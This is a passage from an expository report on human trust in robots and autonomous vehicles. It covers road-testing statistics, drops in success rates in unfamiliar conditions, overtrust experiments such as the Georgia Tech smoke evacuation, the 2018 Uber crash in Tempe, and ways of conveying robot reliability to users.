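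Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, called the 400 years that 100 cars would take to drive 8.8 billion miles "just silly". In a 2025 exchange with Strigini, he pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation at all, not whether cars already operating on a large scale have proved safe enough. Strigini is right about their question, since 100,000 cars on public roads would already be mass operation, and the public would bear the risk of the experiment. But Jones's arithmetic shows that evidence can accumulate fairly quickly once a fleet is large, as it has begun to do for driverless taxis.

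Strigini criticizes the calculation for ignoring everything known about a car except its mileage. Cars go through design reviews and track tests before they reach the road, and road miles should add to whatever confidence these have earned. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) developed a statistical method that uses this earlier knowledge while guarding against optimism. The method helps, but not enough to make road testing sufficient. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applied it to a case with 43 deaths during testing and found that it required 10 to 20 times more miles than less cautious methods, and that the totals were prohibitive under all of them.

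The conditions in which a self-driving car has been driven matter as well as the distance. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* points out that a company can easily accumulate miles on empty roads, where there is nobody to hit. Morris, Siegel and Kelly (2020), in *Towards a Policy-as-a-Service Framework*, warn that measures such as accidents or driver interventions per mile draw attention to what is easy to count and away from unforeseen risks.

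Crude records make this worse. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a program that checks each move a car plans and either allows it or intervenes. In their example, the checker makes 50,000 decisions, brakes needlessly twice and misses two dangers. An assessor couldn't tell from a log that listed only "four failures" how many of them were missed dangers. They show that even assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

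### Why a success rate does not carry over

All of these calculations assume that the robot and its surroundings stay the same. If either changes, the robot's success rate can fall sharply. Strigini accepts that this assumption is normally false, but defends the calculations as a check on whether a claim would hold even under the best conditions.

Fang, Zhuang and Miao (2026), in *SEVO*, trained two control models to pick up clear plastic water bottles, a task similar to picking up the owner's wine glasses. With an ordinary training set-up, the models succeeded 75% and 70% of the time in the room where they had trained. Their success rates were 30% to 35% in unfamiliar rooms and zero in the most extreme settings. A model that learns from demonstrations also learns whatever was constant in them, which may include the colour of the floor.

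The researchers then varied the backgrounds, lighting and clutter during training, shone a red light on the bottles and highlighted them in the camera image. Success rose to 95% and 83% in the training room and was still 85% and 75% in new rooms. The varied training mattered most. Someone who had seen a robot's results only in its training room could not have predicted how much its success rate would fall in a new one.

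A change that a person would hardly notice can make a robot fail far more often. *Physical AI* describes a simulated test in which changing the camera's viewpoint cut one model's success rate from 95.3% to 16.8%. It also describes a two-fingered gripper that succeeded with only 12% of transparent objects because its depth camera could not measure them properly. The success rate rose to 72% once software had filled in the missing depths. The home robot's record with several hundred plastic cups is good evidence of how it will handle opaque cups in that kitchen, but may be almost no evidence of how it will handle glass ones.

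Some recent robots run on foundation models, which are trained on many tasks to turn instructions and camera images into movements. Results are mixed on whether these models cope better with unfamiliar conditions. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested one such model and one simpler model on 28 simulated tasks, and success often fell when the scene, the wording of the instruction or the size of an object changed. By contrast, *WLA³* (2026) reports a model that averaged 81.9% on six real tasks with unfamiliar object positions, lighting and backgrounds. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), no general model scored above 30% on any of the simulated common-sense tasks, such as finding a covered object.

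The results probably differ because the *WLA³* model had trained on demonstrations of its six tasks and only the surroundings changed, whereas the models in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* had no training on their tasks. A robot is much more likely to succeed at a familiar task in an unfamiliar room than at an unfamiliar task. The models in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* also tended to fail in the same ways despite their different designs, so learning that a rival company's robot also handles a task gives an owner little extra reason to rely on their own.

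Evidence from a robot's past operation still has some value after its operating conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much for a driverless car that has operated through the winter and will now operate in summer. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and wants to show that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 driving scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84% confident of this. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises the figure to about 90%.

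At that rate, 1,000 winter scenarios provide as much evidence about summer driving as about 120 summer scenarios. More winter driving soon stops helping, because the assessor still doubts whether the two seasons are comparable. Inferring winter performance from summer driving is harder, so even a perfect summer record justifies much less confidence in a car's first drive in snow.

A software update can weaken the evidence from a robot's past performance, just as a change in its surroundings can. An update that teaches the home robot to recognise glass may also alter how it grips plastic, so its record with several hundred cups only partly applies to the new version. Refusing updates is also risky, because the old version may have a serious flaw. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends weighing the risk of updating against the risk of not updating. The home robot's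 owner can watch it handle the first dozen cups after each update, but a company updating a self-driving car has to repeat far more of its testing or give good reasons why the old results still apply.

### Signs that reliance is unwarranted

Most people will not run 300 trials, but they can look for signs that a robot should not work alone. How much each sign matters depends on what is at stake, and none of them is a reason to supervise a robot that is only handling plastic cups.

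One sign that relying on a robot is not justified is that it is working in conditions nobody has tested. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that safety claims should specify the intended users, the task, the environment and the kinds of contact allowed. A layperson can compare such a claim with their own kitchen, and if the manual never mentions glass, they should assume that nobody tested the robot with it. But they are unlikely to notice that a camera has been knocked slightly out of line. Testing also cannot cover every situation. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that every deployed robot will eventually meet a situation that causes it to make a mistake, however much data it was trained on.

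Reliance is also harder to justify if the robot can fail without detecting the failure. According to *Physical AI*, the width of a gripper's opening and the current in its motor give only indirect evidence that it is holding something, and cannot confirm that the grip is stable. The owner can test this by taking a plastic cup out of the gripper halfway to the sink. If the robot carries on as if it still held the cup, it should not be left alone with glasses. If it stops, it has detected one kind of failure, but only an expert with access to its software and test results can say much about other kinds.

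Laypeople are better placed to judge whether they would have time to take over. They can see how fast the robot moves and how close it comes to people, and they know how far away they would be sitting. *Physical AI* points out that detecting a danger prevents harm only if a person or another system can still act in time. An alarm that sounds as the robot drops a vase, for example, comes too late to prevent the damage.

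Where people cannot step in, the robot needs a fallback, something safe it can do when its normal behaviour fails. Salako and Muhammad describe a common design for cars, in which one system drives, another checks its decisions and a third takes over to bring the car to a state of minimal risk. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend that a robot outside its tested conditions fall back on simple, recognisable behaviour. An owner can test the fallback by pressing the stop button while the robot is carrying a plastic cup, or by switching off the wireless network. A gripper that opens when it loses power is unsafe for carrying hot soup. Passengers cannot safely run such a test in a moving car, so they have to depend on a regulator or an independent tester.

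Finally, there may be no one answerable for harm. The owner can read the rental contract to learn who investigates a failure, who pays and whether the company has excluded the accidents that matter. It is harder to tell whether the company could afford to pay. Kalra and Paddock suggested pilot studies in which developers, insurers, the government and consumers share liability, which could work if an injured person knows whom to approach. A cyclist beside a driverless taxi can read the company's name on the door but check almost nothing else on this list, so someone with access and expertise has to check it before the taxi reaches the road.

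## How well do people judge when to follow a robot?

Some signs that a robot is unreliable are easy to spot, such as taking a wrong turn, spinning in a circle or stopping abruptly. Researchers have staged such failures in front of people and then had the robot tell them what to do. Most people obeyed, though it is harder to say why. In other studies, people ignored robots that had made no mistakes.

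### Following a robot through smoke

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known experiment, which took place at Georgia Tech in Atlanta. The researchers asked volunteers, most of them students, to follow a robot to a meeting room and read an article there, without mentioning an emergency. A hidden researcher steered the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. It led 13 of the first 26 participants straight to the room. With the other 13, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before going to the right one.

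While each participant read behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot was in the smoke, now lit up in red and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked a different way out, through the doorway the participant had used to come in. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had just watched it get lost.

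The researchers then tried worse failures on 16 more people. *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers, gives the size of each group, and the trade magazine Computerworld reported what most of the groups did. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of all 42 participants followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016). The table below combines these reports. Its row for the immobilised robot is what remains after subtracting the other groups from the totals.

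| What the robot did | People | Followed it | Waited beside it | Used the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Led them straight to the room | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Got lost on the way | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Broke down before the emergency | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Was immobilised | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018), a later paper by three of the researchers, reports that 27 of the 29 people who saw a failure followed or stood by the robot, one more than in the table.

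The main result is fairly strong despite the small sample. All 13 people followed a robot they had just seen get lost, and the chance of that would be less than 5% if fewer than about 79% of such people would follow it. The dark room result is the most alarming part of the experiment but also the weakest evidence, because it involved only six people. Four of them failed to leave by the safe exit, but the true proportion could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%.

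It is also unclear whether the first 26 people made a mistake. The robot pointed them to a real exit, and a guide robot in a burning building might well have information that the front way is blocked. A researcher was steering the robot, so it had no ability of its own for their trust to exceed. The wrong turn and the exit signs were evidence against following it, and people did not act on that evidence. But the robot's advice was plainly bad only in the dark-room test, where people followed it least. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers as writing that errors during the emergency were the only thing they found that discouraged people from following the robot.

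### Why they followed

The Christian Science Monitor also reports several explanations from the researchers. Participants may have known they were in no danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Students may also trust technology more than other people do. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) adds that the robot may have become an authority figure under time pressure. According to *The Development of Overtrust*, a psychological study, people in danger may shift responsibility onto the robot.

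The first explanation is hard to combine with the last two, because it requires that participants were not frightened, and the last two are most plausible if they were. Participants' later comments support the first. Several said they had attributed the risk to the experiment, and others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Participants also rated the emergency low for realism. However, people may play down their fear once they learn that the fire was fake.

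Wagner and colleagues suggest that many participants never noticed the exit sign because they were looking almost entirely at the robot. By their definition, a person shows trust only by taking a risk when they know they have an alternative. If participants saw no alternative, the experiment showed that a glowing robot with waving arms can monopolise people's attention. That could get people killed, but it is a different problem from overtrust, and a better exit sign may fix it.

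The same group's simulations support this reading. In one online game, players chose whether to use a robot guide in a maze, and the robot then guided some of them badly. The share who chose to follow it in the next maze fell by 50% when the game presented the task as an emergency. In a later office simulation, which became the model for the smoke experiment, people also stopped following a robot that had got lost. But unlike the smoke experiment, the simulations asked players whether they wanted the robot's help, which reminded them that they could refuse.

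A robot's physical presence may also affect whether people follow it. Wagner and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues in which people threw books in the rubbish when a robot in the room told them to, but not when the robot gave the instruction over a video link.

The group has since found similar behaviour with real robots in a second experiment. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm without warning during a study with 112 people, and about 95% followed the robot to an exit that was further away and less familiar. They mainly compared individuals with groups, and one robot with several, so the result confirms that people readily follow robots but is weaker evidence about whether they still do so after a failure. Wagner reports in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm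 for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that another group's robot influenced only about 12% of evacuees.

### Asking people why

After the smoke experiment, 81% of participants agreed that following the robot meant they trusted it. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, object that the question may have suggested the answer, so they instead asked people "Why did you comply?" without mentioning trust.

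The participants imagined meeting an unfamiliar robot that told them to follow it during a fire alarm, put their identity card on its back, or unplug the internet cable of a cleaning robot that it said had malfunctioned. In one study, 46 people watched videos of two robots, a small box on wheels and a larger one with a partly human shape. In another, 50 people answered online, first about an unexplained robot and then about one sent by a specialist, such as a fire marshal. The table gives the percentage who said they would comply.

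| Request | Small robot (video) | Larger robot (video) | Unexplained robot (online) | Sent by a specialist (online) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow it in a fire | 79 | 93 | 94 | 96 |
| Hand over identity card | 38 | 25 | 26 | 38 |
| Unplug the cable | 88 | 66 | 32 | 44 |

Far more people would follow the robot in a fire than would give it their identity card. The reasons participants gave explain the gap. Several people in the fire scenario said they would not know where else to go, and one wrote that "my only option is to follow". Others invented a job for the robot, such as checking that visitors were supposed to be there. Trust in the robot as a whole cannot explain the gap, because the robot was the same in both cases and participants knew equally little about it.

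These answers are about imaginary robots, and people may act differently when the alarm is real. The answers also depended heavily on how the researchers presented the scene. Most people who watched a video said they would unplug the cable, but only a third of those online did. Still, the study offers a sensible motive for following a doubtful robot, since a poor guide can be better than none. The maze players behaved in much the same way when the researchers offered them a $1 bonus for speed instead of an emergency. Many who said they no longer trusted the robot kept using it for the same reason.

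Weerawardhana and colleagues conclude that the identity card is the best of their three tests of trust, because people feel that they are taking a risk and that they can say no. By that standard, people are much more careful about robots than the smoke experiment suggests. *Perception is Only Real When Shared* describes a brick-collecting game in which players were also free to refuse a humanoid robot's suggestion. They could take a brick they knew to be the most valuable kind or a hidden one that the robot indicated. They took the hidden one in around 30% of cases, perhaps because they trusted the robot too much or wanted to be kind to it.

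### Odd requests in ordinary places

Emergencies are a special case because people have little time to think. Participants had plenty of time in the study of an erratic home robot mentioned earlier (Salem and colleagues, 2015). *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, a companion paper by Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, gives the details.

In one experiment, people were no less willing to follow a robot's requests when it was faulty than when it worked properly. Forty participants came one at a time to a house, supposedly to meet a friend for lunch, but found the friend out and the friend's robot there. For some participants, the robot moved smoothly and did what they selected. For the others, it carried out a selection wrongly and sometimes set off in the wrong direction. It then asked each person to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant and pick up the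 friend's laptop to look for a recipe. Finally, it gave them the friend's password.

When the researchers asked them to explain their decisions, 26 of the 40 (65%) said they were simply following instructions. Eight (20%) mentioned the experiment or said that they would not normally act that way, and six (15%) expressed regret. The researchers suspect that the 20% is too low, because they had not asked whether being in an experiment made a difference. Some participants brought up Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to authority, and some treated the robot as an extension of the researcher. People who thought that way may have reasonably trusted the university not to let them destroy a stranger's post, and the robot's faults gave them no reason to doubt the university.

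The main paper, *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, also found that people's willingness to comply depended on what the robot asked them to do, for instance on whether they could undo the effects. They seem to have considered the possible loss even though they ignored the robot's record.

In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) tested people without telling them they were in an experiment. A remote-controlled robot stood outside a locked student residence at Harvard and asked passers-by to let it in. Of 16 people who came alone, three opened the door. When the researchers disguised the robot as a food delivery machine from an invented company, 16 of 21 did. Groups were more likely than individuals to let the robot in, and ten of 14 groups did so without the disguise. In interviews afterwards, 15 participants said they had considered the robot a possible bomb threat.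 Wagner and colleagues note that 13 of them had still let it in.

The first figure shows that most people who met the plain robot alone kept it out, so they were not obeying robots indiscriminately. The disguise worked because it gave the robot a reason to be there, much as participants in the fire and identity-card studies supplied a reason themselves. Where delivery robots are common, a believable job is decent evidence that a robot is legitimate, but it is easy to fake and a resident at the door has no way to check it.

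### Robots that people ignored

People can also wrongly refuse a capable robot, as some did in Chen and colleagues' table-clearing study when they stopped the arm from moving the wine glass. Nayyar and Wagner's *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* reports much more widespread refusal in a simulated evacuation with 480 online participants.

A robot first led each participant to a meeting room, either directly or by a pointless detour. When an alarm went off, participants had 40 seconds to find a way out. A robot led half of them. The others saw a stationary robot pointing to a second robot further along, which pointed onwards. For half of each group, a crowd ran in the opposite direction. The table gives the percentage of participants who went in the direction the robot indicated.

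| | No earlier mistake | Earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Robot led, no crowd | 75 | 60 |
| Robot led, crowd went the other way | 45 | 12 |
| Robots pointed, no crowd | 27 | 19 |
| Robots pointed, crowd went the other way | 2 | 3 |

When robots that had made no mistakes pointed one way and the crowd ran the other, one person in 60 went with the robots. This is discouraging for designers, because an important purpose of evacuation robots is to draw people away from an exit that a crowd is about to block, and because robots that stand and point are easier to build than robots that lead people through a burning building.

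However, these participants lost nothing by ignoring the robot, because both exits were equally far away. Neither exit was visible from the start, and following a crowd is reasonable when you know nothing else. To show that people underuse such robots, researchers would have to repeat the test with the crowd's exit blocked.

The same difficulty arises with people who say they distrust robots. *Underground mine rescue robotic systems*, a 2026 interview study, quotes a participant who rejected electronic equipment altogether and said that even a 1% failure rate was "not acceptable". Whether this is undertrust depends on the alternative. A 1% failure rate could be too high if the robot helps a rescue team that would go in anyway and its failure would trap them. But if the robot goes in so that nobody else has to, that rate is probably far better than the risk it replaces. Miners also have some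 grounds for doubt. A rescue robot lost power at the Sago mine in 2006 after its tether became tangled, and dust interfered with the sensors of another at Crandall Canyon a year later.

### A supervisor who looked away

People in these experiments decided once or a few times whether to go along with a robot, while a supervisor has to decide every few seconds, for hours, whether to keep watching. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard (2018), in *Overtrust in the Robotic Age*, named self-driving cars and emergencies as near-term settings where overtrust may become a problem. A supervised test car had already killed someone before their essay appeared.

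On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Uber employee in the driver's seat was supposed to be ready to take over. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its account in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

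The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a marked crossing. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency action to stop the car braking for false alarms. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had set the Volvo's own emergency braking system to switch off whenever their software was driving.

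The supervisor was looking at her phone until about a second before the collision. The investigators concluded that if she had been paying attention, she could probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her less hard. They gave the supervisor's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for assessing the risks badly, overseeing its supervisors poorly and doing too little about "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Some months before the collision, the company had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had a camera pointing at the supervisor but seldom reviewed the recordings.

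Lisanne Bainbridge had argued 35 years earlier that people cannot sustain this kind of monitoring, but Uber gave one person the job with little to help her. Parasuraman and Riley would call that abuse of automation as well as misuse. Whether the supervisor overtrusted the car is less certain. She may have thought it was safe, or she may have been bored and not thought about it at all. Either way, Uber would have learned more from reviewing its own recordings than from asking her beforehand how much she trusted the car.

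### What moves trust, and by how much

A single experiment can mislead, so researchers also pool results in meta-analyses. For *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) found 29 studies, of which ten reported usable correlations and 11 reported usable experiments. They sorted the possible influences on trust into features of the robot, the person and the environment.

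Across the correlational studies, factors relating to the robot, the environment and the person had an average correlation with trust of 0.26, which means that a typical factor accounted for about 7% of the variation in trust. The experiments found a larger effect of 0.71 standard deviations, which means that the average person in the condition that favours trust would trust the robot more than about 76% of people in the other condition. The robot's performance, such as its reliability, had the strongest association with trust. The environment had a moderate association, and there was little evidence that the person's characteristics mattered.

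That last result may have reflected a shortage of studies. *Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) repeated the analysis with the larger literature then available. It used the same three categories and found significant influences on trust in each, including the person.

Getting lost did not reduce the number of people who followed the robot at Georgia Tech, which is odd if performance matters most. Salem and colleagues' result suggests an explanation. Their robot's faults lowered people's ratings of it but did not change what people did. Performance may strongly affect what people think of a robot but have much less effect on whether they follow it, at least when they see no easy alternative or assume that someone else is in charge.

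### Why measures of trust disagree

Researchers measure trust in three main ways, and each picks up other things as well.

Questionnaires are the most direct way to measure trust. *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust* describes a typical design, in which people solved puzzles with an industrial robot and rated their trust at the start, after a faultless round and again after a failure. Repeated ratings can show a change that a single score would miss. Participants also had to press a mock emergency button after the failure, so that the researchers could be sure everyone had noticed it. Outside a laboratory, many people would not notice the failure, and their trust would not change.

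The second method is to watch what people do. *A Matter of Height* (2025) describes an unusually careful study, designed to keep people from obeying just because they were in an experiment. The researchers told participants that the study was over. While participants waited for their credits, a tall or a short robot came in and invited them to answer up to 300 more questions, and the researchers counted how many each person agreed to answer. Participants could easily refuse, and the count gives more detail than a yes or no. But it measures compliance, and people can answer a robot's questions out of kindness or boredom without trusting it.

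The third is to record the body's responses, such as heart rate, sweating or eye movements. Sweating increases with any kind of excitement, so a person in a smoky corridor would sweat whatever they thought of the robot. Eye movements are more useful for supervisors. In *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, a 2016 driving simulator study, Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues found that drivers who reported more trust in the automation checked on it less often. The Tempe supervisor's eye movements would have suggested high trust on this measure, but interest in a phone could equally explain them.

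This helps explain why the measures disagree. People may follow a robot they distrust because they have no better guide. They may also conclude that they must have trusted the robot because they followed it, as Wagner and colleagues think the 81% did. Wagner also reports that the paths evacuees take often conflict with what they say they did.

Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether the trust was calibrated, because it leaves out the robot's ability. Comparing how often people rely on the robot with how often it is right is not enough either. Suppose a guide robot points to the safer of two exits in 90 out of 100 fire drills, and consider three groups of people who each face all 100 drills.

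| How the group behaves | Drills in which it follows | Drills in which it takes the safer exit |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the robot | 100 | 90 |
| Follows 90% of the time, at random | 90 | 82 |
| Follows except when the robot is wrong | 90 | 100 |

The second group follows the robot exactly as often as the robot is right, yet it does worst because it refuses good advice in nine drills and bad advice in only one. The third group follows just as often and never makes a mistake. The two groups could give identical answers on a questionnaire. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know whether the robot was right in each drill and what people did.

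The evacuation experiments cannot measure how well people judge when to follow a robot, because each person made only one decision in the emergency and a researcher or a script controlled the robot. Ethics committees will not approve tests in real danger, and participants who know this are hard to frighten. Organizations that run robots are better placed to measure people's judgment. A hospital could count needless stops by logging each time a nurse stopped a delivery robot and whether the robot had been about to hit something. It would also need to record the collisions and near misses in which nobody stopped the robot.

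## What information helps people rely on a robot only where it is able?

In the fire-drill example, the people who did best followed the robot except when it was wrong. To do that, people need information that distinguishes the situations the robot can handle from those it can't, not just information that raises their trust. Researchers have tried several ways of providing this, but many measured only whether people trusted the robot more or felt better informed, not what they then decided.

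### Success rates and failure descriptions

The simplest information a company can publish is how often its robot succeeds. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, examined how people without training in robotics interpret such figures. They collected results and videos for 16 kitchen tasks from three published evaluations of robot foundation models and similar systems. The robots had attempted each task five to 12 times. Success rates averaged 66% and ranged from 20% for pushing down a toaster lever to 100% for wiping a chopping board.

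Participants could see up to four kinds of information about a task. The table illustrates each kind with the task of moving a bottle of tea to the fridge door, and shows the percentage of online participants who later agreed that kind was useful.

| Information | Example | Found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate | The robot estimates it will succeed one time in five | 79% |
| Estimated failure | It may try to pick up the wrong object | 63% |
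| Past success rate on a similar task | It put a can of soup in the fridge four times in five | 84% |
| Past failure on a similar task | It grasped the can but then stopped | 71% |

The researchers presented the real results as "estimates" instead of having the robots produce them, so the estimates were probably better than any a robot could make for a task it had never tried.

The researchers recruited 112 people online and analysed the answers of 101. Each person saw all 16 tasks, each with a different combination of information, including one with none. Participants rated how confident they were in the robot and how comfortable they would be having it do the task in their home. They then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing, which the researchers drew at random according to the robot's real success rate.

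Every kind of information made people feel better informed, and success rates did so more than descriptions of failure. The amount of information explained only about 1% of the variation in people's comfort, and the content mattered much more. People were more comfortable when the success rate was higher, but descriptions of failure did not increase their comfort. That seems appropriate, since someone who learns that a robot may drop a pan lid has a reason to stand nearby.

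Sheidlower and colleagues also estimated how well people predicted what the video would show. They counted anyone who agreed that the robot would succeed as predicting success, and everyone else as predicting failure. Only the estimated success rate improved these predictions, and people who had it were right 61.9% of the time. They would have been right about 66% of the time if they had predicted success every time, and about 76% of the time if they had predicted success only when the estimate was above one half. The low accuracy may be partly due to the scoring, which counts a "neutral" answer as a prediction of failure.

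Past results on similar tasks may have failed to help because the tasks were not similar enough. Three members of the laboratory had matched tasks by the skills they required, pairing the can of soup with the bottle of tea, for example. The robot succeeded with the can four times in five and with the bottle once in five. Across all 16 tasks, the success rate differed from that of the matched task by 30 percentage points on average, although some of this gap must be chance because the robot attempted each task only five times. Nineteen participants wrote that their use of past results depended on how similar the tasks were.

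Sheidlower and colleagues also ran a short in-person study, in which 14 people in a university lobby watched an arm repeatedly try to put soup cans on a shelf. A program trained for that one task, not a foundation model, controlled the arm. Most participants found all four kinds of information useful, with no significant difference among the four. With a real robot in front of them, people worried about specific harms. One pictured a can landing on their ceramic floor, and another asked whether a failure would hurt anyone. The researchers recommend that developers publish both the most common failures and the worst ones.

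Participants in both studies never had to decide whether to let a robot act, and they lost nothing if it failed. The results show that people want this information and broadly understand it, but not that they would then supervise the right tasks. They might not, because when online participants were most confident that a robot would succeed, its average success rate was only about 76%. That rate may be acceptable for handling a banana, but it would barely meet the threshold for the wine glass in the table-clearing study.

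### Showing confidence as the robot works

A published success rate describes the average attempt, whereas a display can show how the robot's chances change from one object to the next. Engineers write software that scores each action before the robot takes it, then compare the scores with the outcomes and adjust them until the displayed figures match the robot's real success rates. The robot must show the figure early enough for the person to act. An owner using the table-clearing scores should let the arm take the wine glass if the display shows 90% and step in if it shows 60%.

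A robot can signal its confidence through movement instead of a number. *Expressing a robot's confidence with motion-based artificial subtle expressions* (2013) describes a robot that turns slowly and hesitantly towards a person before giving advice in which it has low confidence.

Most evidence on whether confidence displays improve decisions comes from decision aids and other AI systems without bodies. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews a 2020 study in which confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but did not by themselves improve the decisions that people and the software made together. This was perhaps because the same cases were hard for both, so a person who saw that the software's confidence was low had no better answer. Confidence displays may help more on a home robot, because if the robot shows low confidence that it can carry a wine glass, most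 owners can carry it themselves.

The evidence for explanations is more mixed. The same 2020 study found that explaining individual predictions had no noticeable effect on calibration. In another study, which *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises, explanations led people to accept more correct recommendations but not to reject more wrong ones. For a robot that can injure someone, rejecting wrong recommendations matters more than accepting correct ones.

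A display is also useful only to the extent that its figures are accurate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which is about software agents, warns that stated confidence can mislead users because it is often poorly calibrated. It suggests testing whether people do better with measured reliability figures. For example, if the home robot's camera sees through a wine glass to the table behind it, the software may report high confidence in a grip that will miss the glass.

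### Prompting only when reliance looks misplaced

People stop looking at a reliability indicator that is always displayed. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, cite an experiment in which participants kept relying too much on a machine with a permanent indicator until the researchers added a separate signal to catch their attention. A robot that stated its confidence aloud before every action would also be annoying. Fukuchi and Yamada therefore wrote software that decides when a cue is worth giving.

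The software first estimates the machine's chance of success at the next task. It then predicts how likely the person is to hand over the task, with and without a prompt, based on their past choices and what they have seen of the machine. It shows the prompt if doing so would bring that likelihood closer to the machine's chance of success. In one case, the machine had an 85.4% chance of success, and the software predicted a 65.7% chance that the person would rely on it with a prompt and a 34.9% chance without one. The prompt would cut the gap from about 50 percentage points to 20, so the software showed it, and the person correctly handed over the task.

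Fukuchi and Yamada tested selective prompts on a task that involved no robot. Each of 52 people went through 60 images of distorted letters, choosing each time whether to read the letters themselves or leave them to a program that was right about half the time. Their choices stayed about equally good as prompts became rarer, whereas choices had got worse in an earlier group who saw the program's confidence at random moments. The method therefore reduced interruptions without making decisions worse, but it did not improve them.

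The prompting software can also fail badly. One participant watched the program get three images wrong and stopped using it. The software still estimated their chance of relying on it at about 96% with or without a prompt, so it gave no prompt while they turned down correct help. With a robot, a prompt also has to come early enough for the person to act, and the warning in the Uber car at Tempe came too late.

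### Showing the situations that matter most

Someone deciding whether to supervise a robot does not need to know what it does on an empty road. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing people only the situations in which the robot's choice makes a large difference, which they call critical states. Many robots learn to score each available action by the results they expect from it. A situation *s* is critical when

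(best score in *s*) − (average score in *s*) > *t*,

where *t* is a threshold that the designer sets. Suppose that on an empty road a car's software gives scores of 10, 9 and 8 to speeding up, holding its speed and braking. The best is only 1 above the average. When the car in front brakes hard, the scores might be −80, −50 and 10. The best is now 50 above the average, and the situation is critical by any sensible threshold.

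In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues ran two simulated drivers for 10,000 time steps each and kept the most critical tenth of the situations. They sorted these into ten groups of similar situations and showed people the most critical one from each group, along with what the driver did. A viewer can look for a wrong action, a harmless situation that the software treats as urgent, or a dangerous situation that is missing.

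The two drivers crashed about equally often, once in 700 steps and once in 640, but the worse one failed in some simple traffic that the better one could handle. Sixty people in three groups saw both drivers in either critical situations, random situations or a one-minute drive, then rated how likely they would be to take control in particular scenes. Those who had seen critical situations were significantly more likely to take over from the worse driver than from the better one. In the other two groups, the difference was not significant. People who had seen critical situations were also less likely to take over in general, so seeing those situations raised their trust in both drivers as well as helping them tell the two apart.

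The participants were not driving, and their ratings of how likely they were to take over are weaker evidence than actual takeovers. The method is also demanding for viewers, because they see only the scenes the robot rates as critical. If a car does not recognise a danger, it will leave that danger out, and the viewer has to notice the omission. In an earlier experiment with 72 people and the video game Pong, a wrong action sharply lowered trust, but a missing situation did not significantly lower it. Huang and colleagues give the example of a car whose critical situations include pedestrians on a crossing but none away from one. The car that killed Elaine Herzberg had much the same blind spot, which is the hardest kind for a viewer to find.

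### Movement that reveals the goal

A person standing beside a robot often has nothing to go on but its movement. In their framework for trustworthy robots, Pagliarani and colleagues distinguish two qualities that make movement useful to an onlooker. *Predictability* is whether someone who knows the robot's goal and surroundings can anticipate how it will move. *Legibility* is whether someone who does not know the goal can work it out from the movement. They define legibility at time *t* as

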